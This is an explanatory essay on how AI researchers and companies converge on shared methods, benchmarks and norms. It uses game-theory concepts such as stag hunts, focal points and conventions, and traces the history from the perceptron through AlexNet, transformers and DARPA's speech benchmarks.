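# How AI researchers and companies converge on shared approaches, and whether that choice can be steered toward safety

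## What are coordination games, focal points and norms?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and companies tend to build systems in similar ways, evaluate them with similar tests and, to a lesser degree, hold similar ideas of how a responsible developer behaves. This is partly because some approaches work better than others. But the value of an approach also depends on how many other people use it, so each participant considers what the others will choose. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on several people's choices, has precise terms for this situation, and philosophers have added to them. These terms are relevant to AI safety because a group that keeps to a practice mainly because its members expect one another to do so could, in principle, keep to a different and safer one.

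A doctoral student in machine learning who is choosing a method for her thesis might train a large neural network of the standard design or work on an uncommon approach that she thinks is slightly more promising. If she picks the uncommon one, reviewers may not know how to judge her papers, and few employers will have a job that calls for the skill. She will also spend months building tools that her classmates can download, because programmers wrote the field's software libraries for the standard design. None of this counts against her idea. The reviewers, employers and toolmakers are in much the same position: reviewers learn the methods that authors submit, companies hire for the methods their engineers already use, and toolmakers write for methods that have users. If all of them expected the uncommon approach to prevail, choosing it would be easy.

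### Equilibria, and three games that are easy to confuse

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each participant, from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), describes it as a combination of choices in which no participant, after learning how the others chose, wishes it had chosen differently. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it, because the definition rules out only gains from changing alone. The student's field might be in an equilibrium that all its members would leave if they could leave together.

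A coordination game is a situation with several equilibria, in which each participant's best choice depends on what it expects others to choose. The standard example is driving, where it hardly matters which side of the road a country uses as long as everyone uses the same one. The players' interests need not coincide exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes two friends who prefer different restaurants, though each would rather eat together at the other's favourite than eat alone. Two companies face the same problem when they want a common technical standard but each hopes it will be its own. Stefan Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, points out that an agreement in a coordination game is largely self-enforcing, because whoever departs from it ends up worse off.

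In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. With the payoffs that the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2024) uses in a Tanner lecture, a player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if the other cooperates, and 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating if the other defects. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to defect. Trust doesn't change that, because a player who was certain the other would cooperate would still defect.

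If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator falls from 4 to 2, cooperation becomes the best reply to cooperation, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Joint cooperation and joint defection are both equilibria. Joint cooperation is better for everyone, but players may defect if they doubt that the others will cooperate, which is why economists also call it an assurance game.

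### Two laboratories and a costly safety practice

Suppose two AI laboratories are each deciding whether to adopt a safety practice that costs money and delays releases, such as lengthy outside testing before any new model goes on sale. If both adopt it, customers and governments trust the whole industry more, and each laboratory gets a payoff of 4. If both skip it, each gets 2. If only one adopts it, that laboratory bears the cost, loses customers and gets 0, while its rival gets 3. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

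| | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A skips** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If both laboratories adopt, one that switches to skipping sees its payoff fall from 4 to 3, so neither wants to switch. If both skip, one that adopts alone sees its payoff fall from 2 to 0, so again neither wants to switch. Both of these cells are therefore equilibria, and the other two are not.

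Laboratory A's best choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B adopting. Adopting gives A an expected payoff of 4*p*, and skipping gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so adopting is at least as good when *p* ≥ 2/3. If A thinks B is 60 percent likely to adopt, it does better to skip, even though it would prefer that both adopt.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), named the two considerations that conflict here. They use "equilibrium selection" for the question of which of several equilibria players will end up in. The equilibrium in which both adopt is payoff-dominant, meaning that it is better for everyone than the alternative. The one in which both skip is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the safer bet for someone unsure what the other will do. A simple test for risk dominance is to imagine a player who thinks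 the other equally likely to do either thing, as Skyrms (2001) does with his hunters in *The Stag Hunt*. At *p* = 1/2, adopting yields 2 and skipping yields 2.5, so skipping is safer. Comparing the losses of a player who switches alone gives the same answer, since that player loses 1 where both adopt and 2 where both skip. Theorists have not agreed on which criterion should prevail. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi later abandoned that priority.

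The threshold depends heavily on payoffs that nobody in a real industry can measure well. If the lone skipper's payoff rises from 3 to 3.5, A needs to be 80 percent sure that B will adopt. At 4, A must be certain, and above 4 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which no degree of confidence is enough. If the lone skipper's payoff stays at 3 but a lone adopter gets 1 instead of 0, A needs only even odds. So a dispute over whether two companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma can depend on a modest difference in how much a company gains by skipping while its rival adopts.

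The game in the table differs from the simplest stag hunts. In Rousseau's story, a hare hunter does not care what the others do, but here a laboratory that skips still wants its rival to adopt, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. The outcome in which both skip is therefore an equilibrium, but not what Lewis calls a "coordination equilibrium", in which nobody would gain if any single player, including someone else, acted differently. Skyrms still counts such games as stag hunts if the effect is small, and this wider usage is convenient. In practice, each laboratory wants the other to adopt whether or not it plans to adopt itself. Even one that plans to skip therefore has a reason to promise that it will adopt, so a promise alone is weak evidence of what it will do.

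Coordination requires more trust in each player as the number of players grows. Suppose there are five laboratories, the benefit arrives only if all five adopt, and laboratory A treats its four rivals' decisions as independent. It needs to be about 90 percent sure of each rival to have the same two-thirds confidence that all four will adopt. In Lewis's extreme example, a millionaire will share his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10, but will keep the money if even one does not, so Lewis would not send his.

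Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee it. Skyrms takes the prisoner's dilemma described above and supposes that after each round there is a 60 percent chance of another. Players can either always defect or cooperate until the other defects and then retaliate. Over the whole run, two retaliators expect 7.5 each and two constant defectors expect 5 each. When the types meet, the defector expects 7 and the retaliator 4. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt, and the confidence in the other player needed to cooperate happens to be two-thirds again. Trust was useless in the single round, and the prospect of future rounds makes it necessary for cooperation but doesn't create it.

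In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) pair races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, and standard-setting with plain coordination. But when they had a language model match 604 strategic AI risks to six standard games, under deliberately generous instructions, each risk fitted about three games on average.

### Focal points

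Players often cannot work out from the payoffs alone which equilibrium to expect. In the driving game, neither left nor right is better, yet people still manage to coordinate. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed an explanation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The later edition, Schelling (1980), describes a questionnaire he gave to what he calls an unscientific sample. It asked people to imagine they had to meet someone in New York City on a given day, with no agreed place or hour and no means of communicating. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

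Such an option is a focal point. People choose it because it stands out and each expects the others to notice it too. Being unique matters more than being the best option on other grounds. When respondents had to choose a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. A focal point can also be unfair. Schelling also gave pairs of players a choice of heads or tails in which matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails paid the reverse. Of the 22 players who stood to gain more from tails, 15 chose heads anyway because they expected their partners to choose heads, and matching would pay them $2 while failing to match would pay nothing.

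A suggestion from someone with no authority can have the same effect. In another of the puzzles, a man has lost $16 and the finder wants a reward. Each must write down a claim in private, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than $16. Before they write, a respected mediator tells each that $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder would be reasonable, and leaves. All fifteen respondents, eight as the owner and seven as the finder, accepted the $5 reward. The results show that people can coordinate this way, but the samples are tiny and the stakes were imaginary, so they don't establish how reliably companies would.

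Which option seems obvious depends on people's shared experience. In *Thomas Schelling*, an interview by Steelman (2005), Schelling explained that many of the people he first asked where to meet in New York were Yale students in the 1950s. At the time, he said, most male students in New England attended men's colleges and met their dates in New York, and their trains all went to Grand Central. Later students almost never gave the station as their answer. Similarly, a dataset that every graduate course uses is the obvious one for reporting results, however well or poorly it measures performance, but it can stop being obvious once new researchers learn with a different one.

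### From habit to convention to norm

Lewis explains how coordinating once can lead to coordinating for decades. People who have met successfully at some place tend to go back there, if only because each expects the other to. Precedent is thus a source of focal points, and each repetition adds another precedent. The regularity then sustains itself, because people conform when they expect others to, and they expect it because they have seen it happen. Lewis calls such a regularity a convention. It can start by luck, without any spoken or tacit agreement. He counts driving on the right as a convention even where the police punish driving on the left, because a driver who expected everyone else to drive on the left would do so too, despite the fines.

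His full definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, is demanding. Everyone conforms to a regularity and expects the others to. Their preferences are roughly alike, and everyone wants all to conform provided that at least all but one do. A different regularity would also have worked if people had settled on it. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

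A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, each student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, but not necessarily knowing that the others know. If someone then says it aloud in front of the class, it becomes common knowledge. In a stag hunt, two laboratories may each be willing to adopt the practice but keep skipping it because neither has learned that the other is willing. A public statement can inform them both in a way that private resolutions cannot, subject to the earlier doubt about promises. Lewis thought that people seldom carry expectations about expectations beyond about four layers. Ken Binmore and other critics reject the requirement that conventions be common knowledge, and it does seem too strict for large populations,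 where new conventions take hold among people who have never considered whether others know what they know.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert raised a different objection. She argued that a convention is also about what people ought to do, which Lewis's analysis leaves out. Lewis had anticipated this complaint. He argued that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks one acts against the preferences of others and usually his own, so others will reproach or distrust him. Gilbert replied that this need not happen, since rational people could follow a convention without blaming anyone who departs from it.

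In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes two kinds of expectation. An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one ought to do. On her account, a social norm exists when enough people prefer to follow a rule on condition that they hold both expectations. Suppose a company publishes its safety tests only because its competitors publish theirs. It has a reason to stop as soon as they do. If it also believes that its peers would hold silence against it, companies may criticize a competitor that stops publishing before they copy it. But if most competitors stop publishing while still insisting that everyone should publish, the company loses its empirical expectation, and Bicchieri's account predicts that its compliance will weaken.

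Norms can also change the game itself. In the example of the two laboratories, if a laboratory that skips alone earns 5, skipping is the better choice whatever the rival does. But if customers, employees and peers impose a penalty of 2 on any laboratory that skips while the other adopts, that payoff falls to 3, as in the table above. Bicchieri argues that social norms commonly work like this, turning situations of mixed motives into coordination games. This works only if the laboratories expect to be blamed and expect the blame to lower their payoff by more than they would gain from skipping alone.

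### What a field converges on, and why

An AI field can converge on methods, measures of progress or rules of conduct, and each involves a different kind of game. A method can be useful to someone even if nobody else uses it, though more users bring better tools and more jobs. A measure of progress is much less useful to a lone user. A benchmark, for example, is a shared task, dataset and score that researchers use to compare AI systems. If only one researcher uses it, there are no other scores to compare, so choosing a benchmark is close to a pure coordination game. Rules of conduct, such as testing a model before release, usually burden those who follow them and may give an advantage to those who don't. Stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas are therefore most likely to arise over these rules, and the ease with which researchers coordinate on a dataset is weak evidence that companies will coordinate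 on restraint.

Convergence can also have several causes. The common choice may be better than the alternatives (merit), or people may choose it because they expect others to (mutual expectation). They may also be responding separately to the same outside circumstance, as in Max Weber's example of people on a street opening their umbrellas when it rains. Cheap chips that happen to suit one kind of computation could affect AI researchers in this way.

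These causes differ in what would change the student's mind. If she is choosing on merit, a demonstration that the other method works better would be enough, even if nobody else switched. If she is choosing based on what she expects others to do, that demonstration wouldn't change her mind until she believed that reviewers and employers were switching too, and a credible announcement that they were switching might persuade her without any new result. If she is choosing because of the chips, a change in prices would be enough.

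In practice they are hard to separate, partly because people inside a convention may not see it as one. Tyler Burge, one of Lewis's critics, imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that they still speak it by convention, because they could have learned another that served them equally well. Researchers who sincerely believe that only one method could work may be right, or they may be making the same mistake, and we can't tell which from their sincerity. Other philosophers, including Cailin O'Connor, treat conventionality as a matter of degree, which seems to fit a technical field better. A method can be good enough to have had a strong chance of winning and still owe part of its dominance to others having already picked it. Even the chips are not purely an outside cause. If manufacturers design new hardware for the method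 that most of their customers already use, those earlier choices help create the price advantage that attracts the next student.

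## Did neural networks win on merit or because researchers moved together?

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training it means adjusting the strengths of the connections, called weights, until its outputs are good enough. Almost every leading AI system in 2026 is a neural network, yet most AI researchers gave up on the approach in the late 1960s, and machine-learning researchers turned away from it again in the 1990s. We can use that history to compare merit and mutual expectation as causes of convergence. If researchers chose on merit, we would expect them to have changed methods when results, computers or data changed. If they chose mainly by watching one another, we would expect them to have sometimes kept avoiding a method after the reason for avoiding it had gone, and then adopted it in a rush.

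### The perceptron and the 1969 book

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. After each mistake, a rule shifts the weights toward the right answer. Rosenblatt claimed, correctly, that this rule finds suitable weights after a finite number of corrections if such weights exist.

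For some tasks, no suitable weights exist. Suppose the machine must answer "yes" only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Each weight must then exceed the threshold by itself. The threshold cannot be below zero, because the machine must answer "no" when both inputs are off. The two weights together therefore also exceed the threshold, so the machine wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are on. Adding another layer of units solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are, and the output can be "yes" when only the first unit is active. But in the 1960s nobody had an efficient way to train a network with several layers.

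Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proved limits of this kind in *Perceptrons* (1969), concentrating on parity (whether the number of dots is odd or even) and connectedness (whether a figure is all one piece). For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Olazaran interviewed people from both sides and found that the neural network researchers already knew about these limits. Rosenblatt had written about the connectedness problem repeatedly. His colleague David Block replied to the book in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either, and that the single-layer machine was only a first step. Bernard Widrow, who had run another early project, told Olazaran that the book was good mathematics but largely irrelevant to the more complicated networks his group was studying.

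Minsky and Papert proved very little about those more complicated networks. They offered an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to many layers would be "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. AI researchers nevertheless came to read the book as proof that neural networks in general were not worth pursuing.

The quarrel was partly about money, because neural network researchers sought funding from the same agencies as researchers in symbolic AI, which used programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Minsky recalled that neural network researchers were trying to fund bigger machines without seeming to get anywhere, and Papert later admitted to "some hostility" behind the work. Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* includes a fairy-tale version in which Papert cast Minsky and himself as the huntsman sent to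 kill Snow White so that her jealous sister could keep the Defense Department's research funds.

The book was not the only reason researchers left neural networks. Olazaran dates the crisis to 1965 or 1966, although by then Minsky had been making some of the book's arguments at conferences for years. Widrow's group had moved on to antennas and telephone systems, where its learning rule worked well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped in 1966, when its funding ran out, and took up robotics within symbolic AI. Rosenblatt continued, but ONR's grants were around $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which could give hundreds of thousands or millions, backed symbolic AI. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

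Leaving neural network research was a defensible choice given the evidence available in 1966. Marshall Yovits, who had managed ONR's support for Rosenblatt, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the hardware of the time, and his colleague Marvin Denicoff doubted that more money would necessarily have produced more progress. But the evidence did not support the broader belief that multilayer networks were hopeless, and researchers' expectations about one another help to explain why that belief lasted. By 1970, ARPA-funded laboratories controlled most access to computers, and most of the people who could have answered Minsky and Papert were working on something else. Even a student convinced by Block's reply would have needed a supervisor, a grant and access to a computer to pursue the work.

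During the 1970s, research on neural networks shrank most in the United States, where ARPA's money mattered most, but stayed relatively strong in Europe, where researchers could read the same proofs. This suggests that the proofs alone were not enough to end the work. The comparison is imperfect because the Europeans were mostly modelling brains and psychology, and a network's failure to compute parity matters less for that purpose.

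In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argued that the sweeping reading of *Perceptrons* resulted from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, and that researchers rewrote the story after neural networks revived. His evidence on who left the field when, and who funded the research, is valuable. His explanation needs more caution, because he assumes that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy and that a side's technical superiority results from its winning. The study can therefore show that social causes played a part, but it can't rule out merit as another cause.

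### A revival and a second retreat

The missing training method was back-propagation. It measures the error at the network's output, uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. In 1986 David Rumelhart and his colleagues showed that networks with several layers could learn this way, which removed the main technical objection of 1969. Others had formulated the method earlier, including Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 and Paul Werbos in 1974 (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, *Neurons Spike Back*, 2018). So an answer to Minsky and Papert existed for more than a decade before the field took it up. The mutual-expectation account predicts such a delay, but the slow computers of the 1970s would also have made the method look unimpressive.

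By the mid-1980s, computing was also cheaper, so people without large grants could afford to experiment. Expert systems, the main commercial product of symbolic AI, would soon disappoint their buyers. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a multilayer network to read handwritten postal codes, using a set of 9,298 digits, and banks later used such networks to read the amounts on cheques.

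The revival faded after 1992, when researchers introduced a form of the support vector machine that worked very well on small datasets. This method looks for the boundary that separates two categories with the widest possible margin. Its training problem is convex, which means roughly that the error has a single valley, so training is certain to find the best solution. The error of a neural network can have many valleys, and training may stop in a poor one. According to Cardon and colleagues, conferences refused neural network papers between 1995 and 2007, institutional support became very rare, and the small group around Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio relied on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. When the main machine-learning conference rejected their papers in 2007, they took participants to a hotel in Vancouver for their own meeting. LeCun's talk there was titled "Who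 Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?"

A computer-vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that nobody could publish on neural networks before about 2010, and that other researchers had to be pressed to have lunch with LeCun when he visited. The researcher said they were cold towards him because his ten-layer networks did no better than the alternatives. LeCun answered that the datasets were too small. Both could have been right. Support vector machines suited the data laboratories had, so preferring them was a judgement on merit. Rejecting papers because the method was not convex is harder to defend, since convexity offers a guarantee about the training procedure, not about how well the trained model will work on new data. These accounts come from three anonymous French researchers who took part in the later revival, so they probably describe the exclusion more vividly than a supporter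 of the other side would.

### AlexNet

In October 2012 Alex Krizhevsky presented a neural network, later known as AlexNet, that he had built with Ilya Sutskever and Hinton. They had entered it in ImageNet, a contest in which programs sorted images into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. A researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed remembered an error rate of 17 percent, against about 27 percent for each of the next three entries. The winners reported a similar gap, with 15.3 percent against 26.2 for the runner-up. The interviewee also recalled that someone asked LeCun whether the network differed fundamentally from his designs of the 1980s, and LeCun said it did not.

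AlexNet's win is very hard to attribute to researchers' expectations of one another. All the contestants had the same images and the same measure of error. The audience had spent years refining other methods and expected one of them to win, and the newcomers knew little about computer vision. If researchers' expectations had been enough to decide the contest, AlexNet would have lost. The later switch to neural networks had more mixed causes, because a young researcher in 2013 could be persuaded both by the striking result and by the many peers who were switching.

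AlexNet also bears on how much time the field lost by neglecting neural networks. Its design was old, but it relied on a new quantity of labelled images and the new practice of training on graphics chips, which manufacturers had designed for video games. Researchers reported in 2009 that such chips could train networks up to 70 times faster, and ImageNet dates from the same year. By that reckoning, the field lost about three years, not twenty, before AlexNet appeared in 2012. Defenders of the neglected researchers could reply that more people and money in 1995 might have produced the software and a dataset of a million images sooner, although chips would still have been too slow.

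### From the transformer to reasoning models

The next convergence happened within neural networks. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), initially for translation. Earlier language networks processed a sentence one word at a time. A transformer computes, for each word, how much weight to give every other word available to it. In training it does this for all the words at once, a kind of parallel work that graphics chips do quickly.

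The transformer spread quickly through natural language processing. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in the field and counted citations in its main archive. In 2021, 46.7 percent of papers cited BERT, a language model that Google had built from the transformer, and 27 percent cited the paper that introduced the transformer. Only one other paper had ever passed 20 percent in a single year. Papers can cite a model without using it, so these figures may overstate how widely researchers had adopted BERT and the transformer.

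The interviews contain evidence for both explanations. BERT gave high accuracy on one task after another, and widespread imitation helps researchers learn where a method works and which obvious ideas fail. But one researcher complained that "everybody collapses on this one approach" and drops everything else, and another said that people do whatever the software makes easy. Shared code had cut the time a new student needed to get started from six months to a few weeks, but work the code did not support then took more effort by comparison. A participant also warned that papers outside the dominant approach get bad reviews. The doctoral student in the earlier example faced the same pressures, which grew stronger in this field because the method had worked.

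Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave companies a further reason to commit in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many models to predict the next piece of a text and measured the loss, which is higher when predictions are worse. With a well-chosen model size, the loss fell roughly in proportion to *C* raised to the power −0.05, where *C* is the amount of computation. Ten times the computation lowered the loss by about 11 percent. This pattern held over a very wide range, so a company could estimate what a larger model would achieve before paying for it. The team also tested an older kind of network that reads in sequence. It did about as well as the transformer near the start of a passage but fell behind later, which is direct evidence that the transformer made better use of long texts.

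Large language models followed, and they became central to the industry after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. During this training the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the patterns that led to correct answers are strengthened. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025, and within weeks most large developers offered a reasoning model. The gains on mathematics and programming were large, and rivals could check the idea for themselves because DeepSeek had described its method, so the rapid adoption is not necessarily a sign of herding.

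### What counts as merit

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known case for merit in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He observes that the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually a general method that can use more computation overtakes it. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep making use of more computation. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, most specialists had been pursuing methods based on human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a program relying on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. In his account, the winning approach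 repeatedly succeeded even though the research community was coordinating on something else.

The gains of 2025 and 2026 fit Sutton's prediction. Developers kept adding computation, both in training and while a model works on an answer, and their models kept improving so quickly that several benchmarks stopped being useful. These gains count against predictions that the approach would have stalled by now.

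Sutton's argument supports less than people sometimes claim, though. The chess program won by search, and the statistical methods that first prevailed in speech recognition were not neural networks. The pattern he describes favours a large family of methods, and it can't show that the transformer is the best of them. All his examples are successes, and he does not count general methods that failed despite plenty of computation. Even the vision networks he praises keep some human design, since convolution assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He remarked that the preference for learning and raw computing power was common among newer entrants to AI, which suggests that convergence was already shaping what newcomers took for granted.

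On the other side, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) uses the decades in which researchers sidelined neural networks as an example of a community misjudging an approach, partly because gatekeepers disfavoured unpopular work. Industry was committing to expert systems at the time, and the paper warns that a loss of diversity today may be a sign of a similar mistake. This is a good reason not to treat consensus as proof of merit, but it doesn't show which of today's neglected ideas deserve more attention. Most ideas that a field neglects are probably neglected for good reasons.

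A second argument, made by Koch and Peterson (2024) in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, is that deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, took over because it benefited uniquely from large datasets and computing power, not because of a major intellectual advance. Sutton could accept nearly all of this, because he thinks a method is good when it can turn more computation into better results. They agree on much of the history but disagree about whether that ability should count as merit. It clearly should for an engineer choosing what to build next year, but it matters less to someone asking whether a different method, given equal investment, would have been as capable and easier to understand or control.

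### The missing comparison

Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking for cases like AlexNet, in which a method wins while most experts expect it to lose. They could also train rival designs on the same data with the same amount of computation, as Kaplan's team did with the older networks. A third way is to study whether groups that had little contact with one another arrived at the same method, but this has become nearly impossible now that everyone reads the same papers and buys similar chips.

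Matched tests help, but they equalize only what the experimenters can measure. Suppose a rival design would need 20 percent less computation than the transformer if both had received equally good engineering, but years of work on chips, software and training tricks have halved the computation the transformer needs and done nothing for the rival. In a test today the rival would need 60 percent more computation (0.8 divided by 0.5 is 1.6), and a sensible company would reject it. These numbers are invented, and the true ones could just as easily favour the transformer. To find out, someone would have to give the rival years of comparable work, which no single laboratory has a reason to fund. A loss for the rival is therefore weaker evidence than a win, because it may reflect only the transformer's head start.

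### Alternatives in late 2026

As far as their developers disclose, the leading general-purpose models in late 2026 still use the transformer and are trained first to predict text, then with reinforcement learning. Most funded alternatives change only one of these elements.

A state-space model carries forward a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each word with all the earlier ones, as a transformer does. Its computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, not the square of the length. Albert Gu and Tri Dao published the best-known version, Mamba, in 2023. Roger Waleffe and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, ran the kind of matched test described above in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), training models with 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion pieces of text. Pure state-space models equalled the transformer on many tasks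 but did worse when they had to copy from the text they were given. A hybrid with a few transformer-style layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. Nvidia, IBM and the Chinese company Alibaba have since released similar hybrids, some of which use other substitutes for full attention. Mainstream developers can evidently adopt a better component when it fits their existing tools and training methods.

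Diffusion language models start with masked or scrambled text and refine many positions at once instead of writing one word after another. This can make them several times faster. In 2025 a Chinese academic group reported that its 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, LLaDA, was competitive with a Meta model of the same size. The start-up Inception sells diffusion language models, and Google has released an experimental one. Their main advantage so far has been speed, and LLaDA still uses a transformer.

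LeCun argues for a larger break because he thinks predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence. He favours world models, which learn from video and other sensory data to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next in a scene, rather than every detail. In 2025 his group at Meta trained one on more than a million hours of video, added 62 hours of robot recordings, and used it to control robot arms that picked up and placed objects in laboratories where the system had not been trained. These simple tasks don't yet show that the approach can match language models at reasoning. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs in Paris, which raised about $1 billion in 2026.

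Sutton also dissents. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that large language models are a poor basis for intelligence because they imitate what people have written and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions.

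## How did benchmarks come to direct AI research?

LeCun and Sutton disagree with most of the industry about what intelligence requires, and no single experiment is likely to settle that dispute. But they and their opponents can agree on whether a program has read a handwritten digit correctly, and benchmarks rely on this kind of agreement. A benchmark has a shared task, dataset and score, and, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a public leaderboard. Its designers divide the dataset into training and test examples. In MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the score is the share of test digits that a program labels correctly. Researchers inspired by brains, logic or statistics can all compete without accepting one another's theories. They only have to accept the test, and they have a reason to do so as long as everyone else reports results on it.

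### A field without a common measure

Koch and Peterson trace the rise of benchmarks using archives, 45 interviews and about 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. They distinguish two ways for a science to judge its results. In organic evaluation, colleagues review a paper, then adopt or ignore its claims over years, weighing accuracy against simplicity, explanation, cost and other qualities. In formal evaluation, a central body picks one or a few measurable qualities and sets a standard test for them, as in clinical trials. Formal evaluation gives quick results that outsiders can understand, but the field gives up some of its freedom to decide what counts as progress.

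Until the late 1980s AI relied on organic evaluation, which worked badly. John McCarthy, who led a school of AI at Stanford, thought that reasoning followed the rules of logic, while Minsky thought that intelligence emerged from many limited parts interacting. Both had programs that solved small puzzles, but neither could show that the other was wrong. McCarthy admitted that the leading groups had "these separate empires" and talked too little. DARPA (formerly ARPA) gave a few elite laboratories millions of dollars a year with few conditions. A history commissioned by DARPA describes programme managers who lacked the expertise to judge the work. They went by how confident a speaker seemed and how the other grant holders reacted, although the grant holders had an understanding not to embarrass one another. When expert systems disappointed their buyers in the 1980s, researchers had no agreed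 evidence of progress to show and lost much of their funding.

### The speech contests of 1987 and 1988

Speech recognition had an especially poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had said it appealed to funders in the same way as schemes for turning water into gasoline. DARPA returned to the problem in 1985 with a small budget. To see what the money was buying, the programme manager Allen Sears proposed that teams compete to transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The most accurate team would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. DARPA called this the Common Task Framework.

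Another programme manager, Charles Wayne, organized the first contest in 1987 with two entries. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a symbolic, rule-based system. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that uses recorded examples to estimate which words most probably produced a series of sounds. BBN unexpectedly won by a small margin. Five more teams joined the following year, and this time the statistical model beat the rule-based system decisively.

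Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entries, told Koch and Peterson that theoretically minded linguists used to dismiss the models as "dumb engineering". Because of the contests, the linguists' theories of language no longer helped anyone get a grant unless they also led to better transcripts, though the results did not refute the theories. The measure of transcript quality was crude because it ignored meaning and counted a trivial word as much as an important one. One speech researcher complained that it was like being back in first grade, but money was scarce and most people went along.

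In the terms of game theory, DARPA had told researchers which test to expect one another to use. It could do this because it had both the authority and the resources, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* points out. The practice then spread without DARPA. David Aha, a graduate student, created a repository at the University of California, Irvine, from which anyone could download standard datasets, and using a dataset as a benchmark became central to applied machine learning for decades, according to *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht. Bell Labs released MNIST, and conferences began to hold competitions without government involvement. Eventually a paper needed a record score to get into the major venues, although a record alone was not enough. A condition of DARPA's grants had become a convention that reviewers enforced much like a norm.

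The episode is a rare case of someone deliberately changing what AI researchers coordinate on. But DARPA had unusual advantages, because it was the field's main funder when researchers had few alternatives.

### From one score to one method

At first, benchmarks didn't push researchers toward a single method. During the 1990s and 2000s, decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks all had supporters. These methods were about equally accurate with the small datasets and slow computers of the time, so researchers could choose between them on other grounds. Many papers included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so favour methods that need little data. Theorists also valued qualities besides accuracy. Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning required a method to use limited data and computation, and Vladimir Vapnik's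 theory linked accuracy to simplicity.

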